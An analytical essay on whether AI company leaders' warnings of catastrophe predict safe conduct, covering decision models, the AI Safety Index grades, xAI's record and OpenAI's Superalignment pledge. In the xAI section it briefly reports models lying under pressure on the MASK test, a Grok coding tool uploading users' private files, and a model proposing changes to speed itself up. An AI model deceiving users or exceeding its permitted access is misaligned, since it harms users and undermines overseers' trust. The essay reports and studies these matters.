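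Building does rule out some combinations of beliefs and expected benefits. If the gambler expected a benefit of only 1, it would stop. "If they believed it, they would stop" is also a good argument about a developer with no rivals. If nobody else could build the technology, *q0* would be 0, and the gambler would stop because the cost of 22 would exceed the benefit of 5. With its other figures unchanged, the gambler builds only if it thinks the risk without it would be more than 17%. So a developer that says there is a 22% chance of catastrophe, and keeps building for a benefit of this size, must think most of the danger would remain if it left.

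The forum commenter's answer is that if OpenAI announced it had made a terrible mistake, stopped, and invited others to audit it, investors, employees, politicians and the public would press its main competitors to stop as well. In the model, this would make *q0* lower than developers think. If the guardian believed a public exit would cut the risk to 12%, building would add six percentage points, and the guardian would need a benefit of more than 6 to continue building. No frontier developer has tried such an exit, so both sides are guessing about its effect.

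### What the price of a precaution reveals

Precautions vary in price, so they can reveal more than the decision to build. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and the developer believes it lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*. If *L* is the weight the developer gives catastrophe, it takes the precaution for safety's sake when *dL* is greater than *c*. Paying therefore shows only that *dL* is large enough. A developer with a weight of 100 would be at the threshold for paying 1 if it expected the precaution to remove one percentage point of risk. So would a developer with a weight of 1,000 that expected to remove a tenth of a point, or one with a weight of 10 that expected to remove ten points. A developer that cares very little about catastrophe may therefore still pay for a precaution if it has great faith in it.

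The sceptic would not pay 1 for the precaution, because removing all of its 0.1% risk is worth only 0.1 to it. The guardian and the gambler would both pay if they expected the precaution to remove more than one percentage point of risk. An expensive precaution is therefore evidence that a developer is worried, unless the publicity or protection against theft it brings is enough to justify the expense. But because the gambler would pay for it too, it is no evidence that the developer's presence in the race makes anyone safer.

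Stated concern helps us work out how much weight a company gives to catastrophe. Suppose a company pays 1 for one precaution and refuses to pay 3 for another that would be just as effective. The product of *d* and *L* then lies between 1 and 3. If its chief executive has said that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and its safety staff think each precaution would remove a tenth of that, *d* is two percentage points. The weight the company gives to catastrophe, *L*, must then be between 50 and 150. If the chief executive had said 0.1% instead, the same conduct would imply a weight between 10,000 and 30,000.

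A company that refuses a cheap precaution looks far worse if it has issued a frightening estimate of the danger than if it has dismissed the danger. Even if the estimate is weak evidence of how the company will act, it makes the company's actions easier to judge. An executive who exaggerates the danger for publicity therefore takes a risk, because every precaution the company skips will look more callous.

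The calculation is rough in practice. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is his own, and he does not run Anthropic. The probability of catastrophe is also only an upper limit on how much risk a precaution could remove, so an outsider needs an estimate of how well the precaution works, which companies seldom publish. When Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, for example, outsiders could see the delay but not how much safety Anthropic expected to gain from it.

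### Wanting everyone to slow down

A developer may want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose the guardian thinks the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5% if every company stopped. While the others carry on, it thinks the chance is 18% if it builds and 20% if it doesn't, so it builds. It would much prefer 5%, but no choice it makes alone can show how strong that preference is.

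Hausman's objection to revealed preference is especially strong when the outcome also depends on other people's choices, as it does here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about lotteries. People prefer some prizes to others even though they cannot choose which one to win, and one way to learn what they prefer is to ask them. So calls by Altman and Amodei for the industry to slow down are relevant evidence that they want a slowdown, which their own training runs could not reveal. But executives can make such calls without meaning them, so the evidence is weak unless they also sacrifice something to bring the slowdown about.

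When a company makes sacrifices to support binding rules, that is better evidence. But critics of the companies can easily miss that even a sincere company might do rather little if its support would barely raise the chance of such rules. If the guardian gets no benefit from building, a rule that stopped everyone would be worth 13 to it (the 13-percentage-point fall in risk times 100). If its support raised the chance of that rule by only one percentage point, that support would be worth 0.13.

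Opposing such a rule is more informative. A sceptic with a benefit of 5 from building would lose nearly all of it under the rule, and so has good reason to oppose it, while the gambler would gain 17 from the lower risk and lose 5. A worried developer might still oppose a rule that it thought would fail. Allowing for that, a company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants for the industry than the fact that it is building.

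### A company is not one chooser

The model treats a developer as a single mind with one set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that institutions, like machines and plants, have no mental states, although observers can interpret their behaviour as choice. A company's decisions result from bargaining among executives, directors, investors and staff, who may disagree about every quantity in the model.

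A company's decisions need not follow a consistent ranking of its options, even if each director has one. Three directors might be choosing between racing, going at half speed and stopping. The first prefers racing, then half speed, then stopping. The second prefers half speed, then stopping, then racing. The third prefers stopping, but thinks half speed gives up the company's lead without making anyone safer, so ranks racing second and half speed last. Two directors then prefer racing to half speed, two prefer half speed to stopping, and two prefer stopping to racing. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting. What the company does depends on which options come to a vote and in what order.

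People without a vote can also have power over a company's decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Someone who inferred the board's preferences from who was running the company a month later would have been wrong.

A chief executive's sincere fear therefore predicts the company's conduct only to the extent that the chief executive controls it. It can be a good guide to decisions that cost the company little or that nobody else much minds, but it is a poor guide to decisions that investors would strongly oppose. The company's past choices are also less informative after its leaders or owners change.

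### "Better us than them"

Worried developers most often give the guardian's reason for building, which is that someone will build this technology, so it had better be someone careful. Amodei makes a version of this argument about governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

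Some people who don't profit from this reasoning also use it. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that does not build frontier models. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This is also a plan to build a feared technology because someone else would. Lifland and Amodei disagree about what a pause could achieve and how much time safety needs, but an outsider could not infer from their plans that only one of them fears catastrophe.

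Still, "better us than them" is a convenient belief for a developer. It lets people keep their salaries, shares and interesting work while believing that they are serving humanity. Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one wants to be true, usually by examining unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. Unlike a liar, the person believes the conclusion. Bengio gives an example when he describes how he discounted warnings about his own life's work.

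The forum argument underrates this possibility. Money is worthless to someone who expects to die in the resulting catastrophe, but the prospect of it can bias the developer's estimate of the risk without openly outweighing the fear. If the gambler persuades itself that building leads to an 18% chance of catastrophe and not 22%, a small shift in a number that nobody knows how to measure, it becomes the guardian. It then has no painful trade-off to make and can describe its concern sincerely.

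Even honest founders would provide misleading evidence here, because the people who start companies are not a random sample. Suppose ten groups consider founding an AI company, and a new company would in fact raise the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Each group estimates the effect without bias, but with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of three points. Any one group then has about a 25% chance of wrongly concluding that its company would reduce the risk. If the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one group reaches that conclusion and founds a company.

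If a new company would really lower the risk by two points, at least one group would almost certainly think so. But at least one founder would be almost as likely to believe "better us than them" if that were false, so the existence of such a founder is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. The same estimate from a randomly chosen group would have a ratio of about 3. Founders who talk to one another will share some of their errors, which changes these figures but does not remove the selection effect.

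Since the belief itself proves so little, it is better to ask what would show it to be wrong. The belief is partly that the company is more careful than whoever would take its place, which outsiders can check by comparing companies' practices. It is also that the company's presence does not make its rivals hurry. That is harder to establish, but it would count against the company if rivals repeatedly moved up their own launches in response to its releases, or if they slowed down when it did.

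The argument also justifies only enough speed to stay ahead of the rivals a developer fears. If those rivals are Chinese, an American company needs to stay ahead of them, but it doesn't need to beat another American company by a few weeks. A developer that cites China but moves faster than this requires is acting on some other motive or a different belief about the race.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This goes further than the "better us than them" argument requires. If rivals carried on anyway, a developer relying on that argument might keep building because it thought this made a terrible outcome slightly less likely. The promise rules out that reason for continuing, which the developer could otherwise use indefinitely.

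It is a very weak test, though. The condition is met only if the company's own leaders come to believe something they have strong reasons not to believe, and "impossible" is an extreme standard. Lifland says that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, not that safe AI is impossible. He also doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic could be building far too fast without ever meeting its own condition for stopping. Lifland also supports giving governments the power to block dangerous training, despite "many huge problems" with doing so, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public's interest. A condition that outsiders could check would specify a result, a deadline and a judge who does not work for the company.

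## Safety grades of companies whose leaders warn and of those whose leaders do not

Altman and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction published on 30 May 2023. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and two co-founders of xAI also signed it. xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given similar warnings elsewhere.

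Other companies' leaders did not sign the statement. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, an announcement posted at the time, said that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta". The evidence that the Future of Life Institute later compiled lists no signatory from Meta, the French company Mistral, or the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

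The sentence that company leaders signed proposes no policy and commits nobody to anything. An outsider can roughly check whether such warnings still indicate safer behavior by comparing the safety grades of companies whose leaders warn with those of other companies.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest set of grades is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from the companies' own documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey of each company. They organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

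Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Owner's country | Leader has warned of extinction | Answered the survey | Score, Winter 2025 | Score, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
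|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | D |
| Meta | US | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | F |
| Z.ai | China | Disputable | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | F |
| xAI | US | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | F |
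| DeepSeek | China | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | France | No | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

These grades reflect the safety practices that outsiders can see. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. For example, it couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information.

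### The comparison

The four companies whose leaders have clearly warned of extinction average 1.90 (about a C), and the other five average 0.77 (about a D−). Without xAI, the first group averages 2.32.

The averages depend on who counts as having warned, but companies whose leaders warn score higher in each case. Z.ai's chief executive signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Counting Z.ai among the companies whose leaders warn gives that group an average of 1.70 and the remaining four companies 0.75. Google DeepMind's classification is also debatable. Hassabis often discusses extreme risks, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out." Classifying Google by Pichai's statement, and leaving Z.ai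 in its original group, gives averages of 1.86 for companies whose leaders warn and 0.98 for the rest.

The gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Of the 126 ways to choose four companies from these nine, only four give an average grade of 1.90 or more.

The grades also give a rough likelihood ratio. All three companies that scored a C or better have leaders who warn, compared with only one of the six that scored lower, xAI. Companies with at least a C were therefore six times as likely to have leaders who warn. Nine companies are too few to establish much, since counting Z.ai among those whose leaders warn would halve the ratio to 3.

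The institute itself is more sceptical. It found that public messaging by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies did business and lobbied, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The two findings are compatible, because a company can do much less than its leaders' words suggest and still do more than a company whose leaders say nothing.

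### Other explanations for the gap

Companies whose leaders warn differ from the others in many ways, and some of those differences separate high scores from low ones just as well:

| How the nine companies are divided | First group's average | Second group's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has warned (Z.ai counted as no), or not | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Leader has warned (Z.ai counted as yes), or not | 1.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
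| American-owned, or not | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Answered the survey, or did not | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

American ownership predicts the scores about as well as leaders' warnings do. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2 when only the five American-owned companies are counted, because xAI and Meta both scored below a C and xAI's leader has warned of the danger. Meta, whose leaders have often belittled the danger, scored twice as high as xAI.

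A company's country affects both what its leaders say and the safety grade it gets. Chinese companies operate under binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, and the institute suggests that this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary safety commitments. DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public, and according to a Reuters report in the institute's evidence, the Chinese government told the company not to talk to the media without approval. An outsider therefore can't infer from their silence that DeepSeek's leaders are unconcerned.

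The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack, and it is one of the 37 indicators. Between the two editions, Meta began answering and its score rose by 0.22, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell by 0.52. But this doesn't prove that answering changed the scores, because a company that is becoming more careful may also become more willing to describe what it does.

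Resources probably matter too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest public models and can afford large testing teams, which a smaller company such as Mistral may be unable to match. But money alone is clearly not enough for a good grade, since Meta and Alibaba have plenty.

Part of the correlation arises because the Index counts leaders' warnings toward a company's score. One indicator in the information-sharing domain grades how openly a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another records whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The effect seems to be small. When the published letter grades are converted back into numbers, the gap between companies whose leaders warn and the rest is about 1.23, and it falls only to about 1.18 without the information-sharing domain. A company's reputation for concern may also have influenced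 its other grades, because every expert received the full file of evidence, including the leaders' statements.

The graders might also favour executives who agree with them. The October 2025 statement was the institute's campaign. One of its experts, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and two others, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, signed it. Even if so, agreement did not secure good grades for xAI, which got an F, or Z.ai, which got a D− less than a year after its chief executive signed the institute's statement.

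Following the same company over time would remove many of these differences. Meta's leaders began to talk more about catastrophic risk after a reorganisation in 2025, and only Meta's score rose between the two editions. The institute thought that Amodei's public warnings had become sharper, including an estimate of a roughly 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but Anthropic's score stayed the same and the company weakened its promise to pause. These two cases conflict, so they are weak evidence either way. Small changes in score also may not reflect changes in conduct, because the institute replaced some of its experts between the editions and added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

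### Existential safety

The Index's existential safety domain covers whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, how it monitors its own models for signs of misalignment, and what safety research it does or supports. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

The three companies with the highest marks in this domain all have leaders who warn, so even here warnings are associated with somewhat better marks. But the experts found that these companies also had "no explicit safety strategy", and attributed their higher marks to their research and their support for outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". In a comment published with the grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards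 credible safety plans "scandalous".

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), acknowledged that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had become more explicit about existential risks, but added that "this rhetoric has not yet translated into quantitative safety plans". It also found no concrete strategies for dealing with failures of alignment. The best mark in the domain was a D, so the leading companies improved by at most a third of a grade in the following half year.

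A low mark here may partly reflect the state of the science. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, no company can publish a convincing plan for doing so, however sincere its leaders are. That might excuse companies for lacking a plan, but it doesn't make building such a system without one any safer.

### Compliance with the White House commitments

A measure that ignores what leaders say about extinction would avoid some of the Index's problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, released in August 2025, comes close. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to 16 companies (the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024). It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company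 and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80.0% and Google 76.7%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 23% according to its results table. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Low marks in this area don't prove that security is poor, since publishing defences may help an attacker, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

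The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected the companies' existing conduct and may have done little to change it.

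Five of the 16 companies had a chief executive among the leading signatories of the extinction statement, counting Hassabis for Google. Their scores averaged 62.7%, modestly higher than the 49.1% average for the other eleven. Among the five, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 75%, but Inflection and Stability AI scored only 36.7% each. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7% without a chief executive among those signatories.

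Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, predicts the scores much better. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership earned some companies a point directly, and companies that already took safety seriously may have been more eager to join. The six are also among the richest AI developers, and companies like Adobe and Salesforce have less reason to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

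A company's line of business also affects how much it says about risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed public statements by the world's 100 largest companies and found that 32% acknowledged no AI risks and that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. But companies rarely acknowledged misalignment, and those with the most responsibility for addressing a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Building advanced AI gives a company more reason both to discuss AI's risks and to test for them, so comparing all kinds of companies can make warnings look more predictive than they are among frontier developers.

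### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers a narrower group, the twelve companies that published safety frameworks after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

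Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have scored much higher by copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most could therefore decide that a risk was acceptable after discovering it, so their frameworks are a poor guide to what they will do.

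The four companies whose leaders have warned of extinction average about 26% on this measure, and the other eight about 16%. But most of the advantage comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta described threats in more detail and Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. xAI scored 16%, the same as Nvidia, whose chief executive plays down the danger. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did the work, had helped G42 write its framework.

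This result only partly corroborates the Index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain. The institute's experts did their own grading, however. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, so a company could score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had in May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

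## Elon Musk's warnings and the safety record of xAI

xAI got an F in the latest AI Safety Index, although its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive in the industry. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". In 2017 he urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI early because it threatened the existence of civilisation. He put a number on the danger in March 2024, saying that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he gave a 20% chance of annihilation.

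The first of these warnings came more than eight years before xAI existed, so Musk didn't invent them to promote it. He had put money into AI start-ups by 2014, but calling the technology deadlier than nuclear weapons would have been a strange way to advertise them. According to Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm, he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit, safety-minded counterweight to Google. He gave it tens of millions of dollars, which is better evidence of sincerity than a tweet.

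But by 2017, about two years after OpenAI's founding, Musk was frustrated with its pace and worried that it was falling behind Google. His fear that a careless company would lead AI development had become a reason to go faster. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and its other leaders refused.

### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. xAI was founded that same month, according to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025). The company began training its first model, Grok 1, in about August 2023, before the six months were up.

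This did not break the letter's terms, because Grok 1 was weaker than GPT-4. But a pause that applied only to systems beyond GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while leaving a new company free to catch up. Someone who cared only about beating OpenAI had as much reason to sign as someone who feared extinction, so Musk's signature is very weak evidence of which motive he had. Delaying xAI's first training run by less than two months, until late September, would have been better evidence.

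### The framework xAI promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. xAI met the deadline that day with a draft, which it expected to apply to future models "not currently in development". The draft therefore did not cover Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months but did not do so until 20 August. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

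xAI issued the December 2025 version two days before a California law requiring such frameworks took effect. In it, the company calls exact scenarios for losing control of AI "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That is a defensible view, but an odd one for a company whose chief executive talks about a 20% chance of annihilation.

The only numerical limit that xAI set there for loss of control is that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The limit for biological and chemical weapons is much stricter, and a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. But xAI also writes that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular test. It says that it "may" shut the system down if it learns that a catastrophe is imminent.

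### Releases and incidents

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025, and Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world", as CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* recounts. Training it had taken more than ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Yet xAI published no safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that earlier Grok models had come out without one too. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but by then such reports were standard in the industry, even if other companies sometimes published theirs late. xAI said that it had tested the model internally and gave no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes the tests, is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

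A safety report costs little for a company that can afford to train such a model. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing one on time costs $1 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. Anyone who declines to pay values avoiding catastrophe at less than $100 billion, which was under a third of Musk's own fortune at the time. It is hard to believe that he values it so little. He probably thought the report would reduce the risk by even less than that, or nobody at xAI connected the decision with the danger he discussed on podcasts. In either case, an outsider who relied on his warnings would have predicted xAI's decision wrongly. xAI also can't easily blame its investors or board, because Musk has far more control over the company than most chief executives have over theirs.

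The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler. xAI deleted them, apologised and blamed a code update. It had blamed rogue employees for earlier episodes, such as one in May 2025 when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. After that episode xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions, review changes to them more strictly and monitor its answers around the clock, but those measures did not prevent the July posts.

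Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and only later stopped Grok from undressing real people in pictures. Also that year, Grok's coding tool could upload everything in the folder where someone ran it. The programmer Simon Willison relayed one user's complaint that it had uploaded their password database, documents and photos. Musk promised to delete all the data, and the company disabled the feature and published the tool's code.

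These incidents were far from catastrophic, and a chatbot that posts slurs is not necessarily closer to killing people. They are better evidence of how xAI finds its mistakes, which is usually by releasing a product and fixing it after the public complains. xAI presents this as a strength, writing in its framework that putting Grok on X exposes it to public scrutiny and lets the company respond quickly. That can work for offensive posts, which xAI can delete, but it is a poor way to learn about the failures Musk warns of, because they might leave nobody to respond.

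### The case for xAI

Musk has a theory of how xAI makes the world safer. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He also thought that OpenAI was training its models to lie for the sake of political correctness. xAI still promises "maximally truth-seeking" AI in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

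The theory is right that honesty is very important, since an AI that deceives people would undermine most methods of checking whether it is safe. But an AI could understand people perfectly without caring what happens to them. It could also find them interesting and still harm them, as biologists do with mice in experiments.

xAI also did not behave as if honesty were its main safeguard. If it had, it would hardly have set a limit that let a model lie in nearly half of its tests. Grok 4's behaviour fitted the theory badly as well. In July 2025 testers found that when they asked it about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering.

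Another defence is that xAI started late, more than seven years after OpenAI and about two years after Anthropic. xAI published a draft safety framework less than two years after its founding, while Anthropic took more than two and a half years to publish its first. But xAI had several earlier frameworks to copy, which Anthropic did not. Starting late also did not stop xAI from competing on capability. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that the company claimed the top benchmark scores when it launched Grok 4.

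xAI's reporting has improved since then. It published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on the days it released those models, before the California law took effect. Criticism of the Grok 4 launch may have helped, as may new European rules. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, goes much further. (SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.) The company gave outside evaluators a version without safeguards so that they could check its hacking abilities. It also reported these results for its own tests:

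| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives forbidden help after standard attempts to trick it | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gives forbidden help on StrongREJECT, another set of such attempts | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Lies under pressure, on a modified version of MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Abandons a correct answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Three of the four results got slightly worse, but all are low. The dishonesty rates are far below the 50% limit, though xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. So xAI has probably become better at stopping misuse, or at least at showing outsiders what it does to stop it.

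The Future of Life Institute could not consider this card because it had stopped collecting evidence in June. It credited xAI only with a fuller framework and found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", though xAI's web page *Trust & Safety* states that the company actively hires safety researchers. xAI also deserves some credit for its numerical limits. The institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and several of xAI's already are. It complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of those limits to a decision about release.

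Progress on preventing the loss of control of AI, the danger Musk talks about most, is harder to find. SpaceXAI writes that the card's main purpose is to describe what Grok 4.6 can do, and the card has 21 pages on tests of the model's usefulness and 11 on safety. The last two tests in the table are the only ones that cover what SpaceXAI calls controllability and related behaviours, and neither measures whether the model would resist shutdown or evade oversight.

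The institute had also told xAI to add AI research to the dangerous capabilities it tests for, because a model that can improve its successors may speed up development beyond what people can supervise. SpaceXAI now measures this ability but treats it as a goal. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours on 297 ideas for making itself run faster and proposed seven code changes, three of which the company adopted. The gains were small, at most about 3%, but the company describes better performance on such work as progress towards models that help build more capable ones.

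### "Dario is right"

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) calls the listing the biggest initial public offering on record. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing.

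Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", according to Brewster's Yahoo News report *'Dario is right'* (2026). Nine days later SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable model so far. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it used a new base model and was trained for longer on harder tasks. It also had new safeguards, and SpaceX claimed record scores for blocking malicious requests in biology and hacking. SpaceX built the hacking test, HackerBench, itself.

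The launch is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because the company must have done most of the training before Amodei's essay appeared. The company's later schedule is more relevant, and there is no public sign that Musk postponed a training run or accepted a new limit on one after the essay. xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, but so did its main American rivals. In November, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that Musk measures success in AI by revenue per GPU, the type of chip that runs the models.

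Musk has endorsed a slowdown twice, in 2023 and 2026, and both times his company was behind. A trailing company has less to lose from a general slowdown than the leaders do, and it may catch up if the leaders slow down more. His support would be more informative if he gave it while ahead or offered to slow down first.

All of this is consistent with Musk being sincere about his fears. While launching Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone who thinks the outcome no longer depends on him has little reason to stop building or to take precautions. Even when fear of that kind is sincere and long predates any company that might profit from it, it may give an outsider almost no evidence of how carefully the company will behave.

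## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to alignment research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work on aligning superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade. It admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised computing power for the work, specifically "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist.

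Scott Alexander took the pledge as strong evidence that OpenAI really cared about alignment. He called it "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture", in a blog passage reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki. This argument, that the pledge was a costly signal, would have been good if OpenAI had already spent the resources, but the pledge had cost it nothing when it was announced. The pledge also helped with hiring, since the announcement ended by asking researchers to apply.

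### What the wording fixed and what it left open

OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to alignment research over a set period. The pledge did not cover computing power it secured later. Leike confirmed this in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview that month, and gave mid-2027 as the deadline for solving the alignment problem. The limit was easy to miss when people described the pledge loosely. When Leike appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host said that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, and left out "to date".

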